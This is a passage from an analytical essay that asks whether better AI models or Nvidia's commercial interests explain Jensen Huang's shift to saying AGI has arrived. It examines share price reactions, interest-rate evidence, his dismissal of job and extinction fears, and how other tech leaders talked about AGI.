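In his September post, he summarized what happened next as "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years." OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. It was the company's first model designed to work through a problem at length before answering, which is close to the ability Huang had described at Stanford six months earlier. In September 2025 he told Gerstner that reasoning had arrived about a year before, which matches o1's release. About six weeks later, he said in London that "we're already there".

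The order of events therefore fits the idea that the technology changed Huang's mind. He named an ability that AI lacked, developers supplied it, and he began speaking of AGI in the present tense. I put more weight on this sequence than on anything in the Fridman interview, because he named the missing ability long before he had any reason to say that AI had acquired it.

Better AI doesn't fully explain the change, though. Huang cited no results for Astra, even though it did extremely well on several hard benchmarks that month. He had also told Fridman in March that AGI had been achieved, when the best models were scoring under 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. If AGI already existed in March, Astra can't have brought it in September, unless Huang had raised his standard in between without saying so. And TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points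 out that Astra trailed Claude in some areas, so it isn't obvious why AGI arrived with Astra in particular.

Astra's release might explain how Huang moved from "for many tasks" to "AGI has arrived" in eleven days, but not why he celebrated a milestone he had just called senseless.

### Does Nvidia gain from the claim?

Roytburg reports that after the September post, the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. TechSpot wrote that Huang sounded in both March and September as if he was just trying to sell more chips. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* made the same complaint and asked whether he was "the CEO who cried AGI".

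The answer to Marcus's question is yes, and the incentive is large. On the August call, Nvidia said it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs. It also said OpenAI was using or planning to use about 12 gigawatts of its hardware, measured by the electricity the data centers need. Nvidia earns about $25 billion per gigawatt from its Blackwell systems and about $40 billion from the Vera Rubin systems that follow them. If OpenAI's 12 gigawatts consisted entirely of those two generations, Nvidia would earn between $300 billion and $480 billion from them.

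Huang also expected two of the labs to go public soon. Nvidia's stakes in them would probably be worth more if investors believed the labs had built AGI, although this is an inference and Huang has not said it.

The wording of the post also supports the critics, since Huang began and ended with chips when nobody had asked about them. The August answer is weaker evidence, because Reitzes had asked about demand for Nvidia's products and Huang could hardly avoid the subject. TechRadar reports that Huang said we need to get 400,000 GPUs online, which makes the post sound more like an advertisement than it was. He wrote only that they were coming, so presumably somebody had already ordered them.

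But Nvidia was already selling AI chips in November 2023, when Huang was still only forecasting AGI. He had the same incentive then, so it can't by itself explain why his answer changed.

Perhaps the best sales pitch for chips changed instead. In 2023 AI companies were buying chips in the hope of building something much better, and a forecast of AGI within five years gave them a reason to continue. By 2026 they had spent so much that their investors wanted to see profits, so it helped to say that AI was already doing valuable work. This is plausible, but the same reasoning could explain almost any answer, so it doesn't show why Huang moved from one to another. Companies need chips to build AGI if it is coming, to run it if it is here, and to produce profitable tokens if it doesn't matter.

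Some of what he said was also poor salesmanship. If he was trying to sell chips to Fridman's listeners, he could have chosen a better example than the 50-cent app and left out his remark that agents had no chance of building Nvidia. In January he had dismissed "God AI" altogether. He also corrected the number of chips in his post from 300,000 to 100,000, though OpenAI would probably have objected if he hadn't.

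Nvidia also didn't need more customers in the short term. Its executives said in August that demand was on course to double in the following year, but that they could supply only enough for revenue to grow by about 70%. More excitement about AGI wouldn't increase that supply, but it might help Nvidia raise its prices or persuade lenders to finance data centers that open years from now. Nvidia had just announced partnerships to raise over $500 billion from outside investors for the labs' infrastructure, so those investors' confidence may matter more to it than another order.

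The head of a cryptocurrency company called Huang the "most credible referee", Roytburg reports. Huang knows a great deal about what the labs are building, but having $50 billion invested in them would normally disqualify a referee. His expertise is a reason to listen to his evidence, but he gave none in September.

Huang's resignation, reported in Mills's *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), may give us a better test. Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026) says that Nvidia has no plans to bring him back as chief executive. If he still says that AGI is here, we can rule out his job as the reason, though probably not his Nvidia shares.

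### What did the stock market make of it?

Declaring AGI didn't raise Nvidia's share price, if that was Huang's aim. Roytburg reports that the shares fell 0.3% after the Fridman interview and 2% on September 8, the first trading day after his post. She concludes that investors either didn't believe him or had already taken AGI into account.

A third possibility is that investors learned little new about Astra from Huang's post. OpenAI had released the model on a Thursday, so they had all of Friday to react to it before he posted on Sunday.

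On September 8, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, and shares in the investment company SoftBank rose 2%. Gil Luria told Roytburg that traders were responding to Astra by buying shares in the companies most dependent on OpenAI. He said Nvidia was "too big to grow," so traders sold its shares to buy others. The size of Nvidia's investments fits his account. Even if Astra had doubled the value of all $50 billion of them, Nvidia's $4 trillion value would have risen by only about 1%.

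Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading while executives were speaking on the August call. The executives had forecast 70% revenue growth for the next fiscal year, when analysts had expected 44%. That forecast explains the rise much better than a remark about AGI near the end of the call.

The economist Basil Halperin has a deeper objection to using share prices. A share is worth the profits that investors expect from it, discounted by the interest rate, and he thinks that real AGI would raise interest rates by speeding up economic growth. A company that will earn $100 a year forever is worth $2,000 at an interest rate of 5%, but only $1,000 at 10%. If AGI caused that rise, it would also have to double the company's profits to keep its value the same, so Nvidia's shares could fall even if Huang were right.

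Halperin would instead look at real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth raises them by about one point. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, he believes, but Astra hardly moved them. He also pointed Roytburg to research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that when a major model comes out, yields on long-term US government bonds typically drop by over 0.1 percentage points and stay lower for weeks. He thinks this would suggest that the releases have tended to disappoint investors.

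All this is evidence about whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. We can learn very little from it about Huang's motives, because people can say something to make money and fail to make any.

### AGI without the job losses

Huang claims both that AGI is here and that we have little to fear from it. According to 龙, he said at the All-In Summit that predictions of human extinction were made up and irresponsible. He also said that some forecasts about jobs had turned out wrong, such as that AI would replace radiologists within five years or eliminate half of entry-level jobs within months. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* that he called fears of existential threats a "distraction" later that month. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* quotes him as wanting to develop AI "as fast as we can", despite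 warnings from other industry leaders.

This is probably the ideal combination for a company that sells chips. Customers have a reason to buy if they think AI is already as capable as people, but if voters think it will take their jobs or kill them, governments have a reason to restrict it and towns have a reason to refuse data centers. Huang is aware of the politics. When President Trump phoned in during the summit to praise data centers, Huang said it took courage to support them while polls showed most people opposed them.

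We can only infer that Huang says these things because they help Nvidia, and there is some evidence against it. He used the radiologist example in the No Priors interview, months before he told Fridman that we had achieved AGI, so he didn't invent it to make that declaration more reassuring. He may simply believe both claims.

Whether both can be true depends on what he means by AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and it would be surprising if that didn't affect their jobs. The claims are much easier to reconcile if AGI only has to be useful, or good at many separate tasks. Even then, Huang's own example is a problem, because a car that drives itself with a tenth of the accidents obviously threatens taxi drivers' jobs. On the August call he said that AI infrastructure was "creating so many jobs", but he was talking about building data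 centers, which does little to help people who drive for a living.

Playing AGI down could also serve Nvidia's interests. If customers saw AGI as a finish line, they might wonder whether to keep buying chips after reaching it, whereas the demand for useful work has no obvious end. But someone with no commercial interest could also agree with Huang. An opinion piece in TechRadar argued that he might be "right for the wrong reason", because how people use today's imperfect AI matters far more than whether it qualifies as intelligent.

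### Were other technology leaders changing their answers too?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also started speaking of AGI in the present tense, welcoming people to the "AGI era" when the company released Astra. But Kanchwala reports that Brockman also suggested people might eventually see the model as a landmark on the way to human-level AI, which implies that AI has not reached that level yet. Three days later, Huang went further than Brockman by saying flatly that "AGI has arrived".

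Sam Altman's statements look more like Huang's in August. In early 2025 he was confident about building AGI but dismissed the term. OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying their payments to AGI in April 2026. It seems as AI improved, people in the industry became more willing to say AGI was close or already here, and less interested in what the word meant.

Huang was therefore an early part of a wider change, having said "we're already there" ten months before Brockman's announcement. The wider change doesn't help us decide whether better AI or commercial interest explains Huang's new answer, because Brockman and Altman had watched the same models improve and had at least as much to gain as he did.

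People with no AI products to sell are a more useful comparison. Halperin told Roytburg that the models are "astounding" but that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He was applying the standard of a well-educated adult, which Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage have turned into a list of ten tasks. These include laughing at the right moments in a film, learning a new video game within hours, and writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. Almost no well-educated adult could write that screenplay, so critics of AI can also set an odd threshold for AGI, although Marcus and Brundage did publish theirs.
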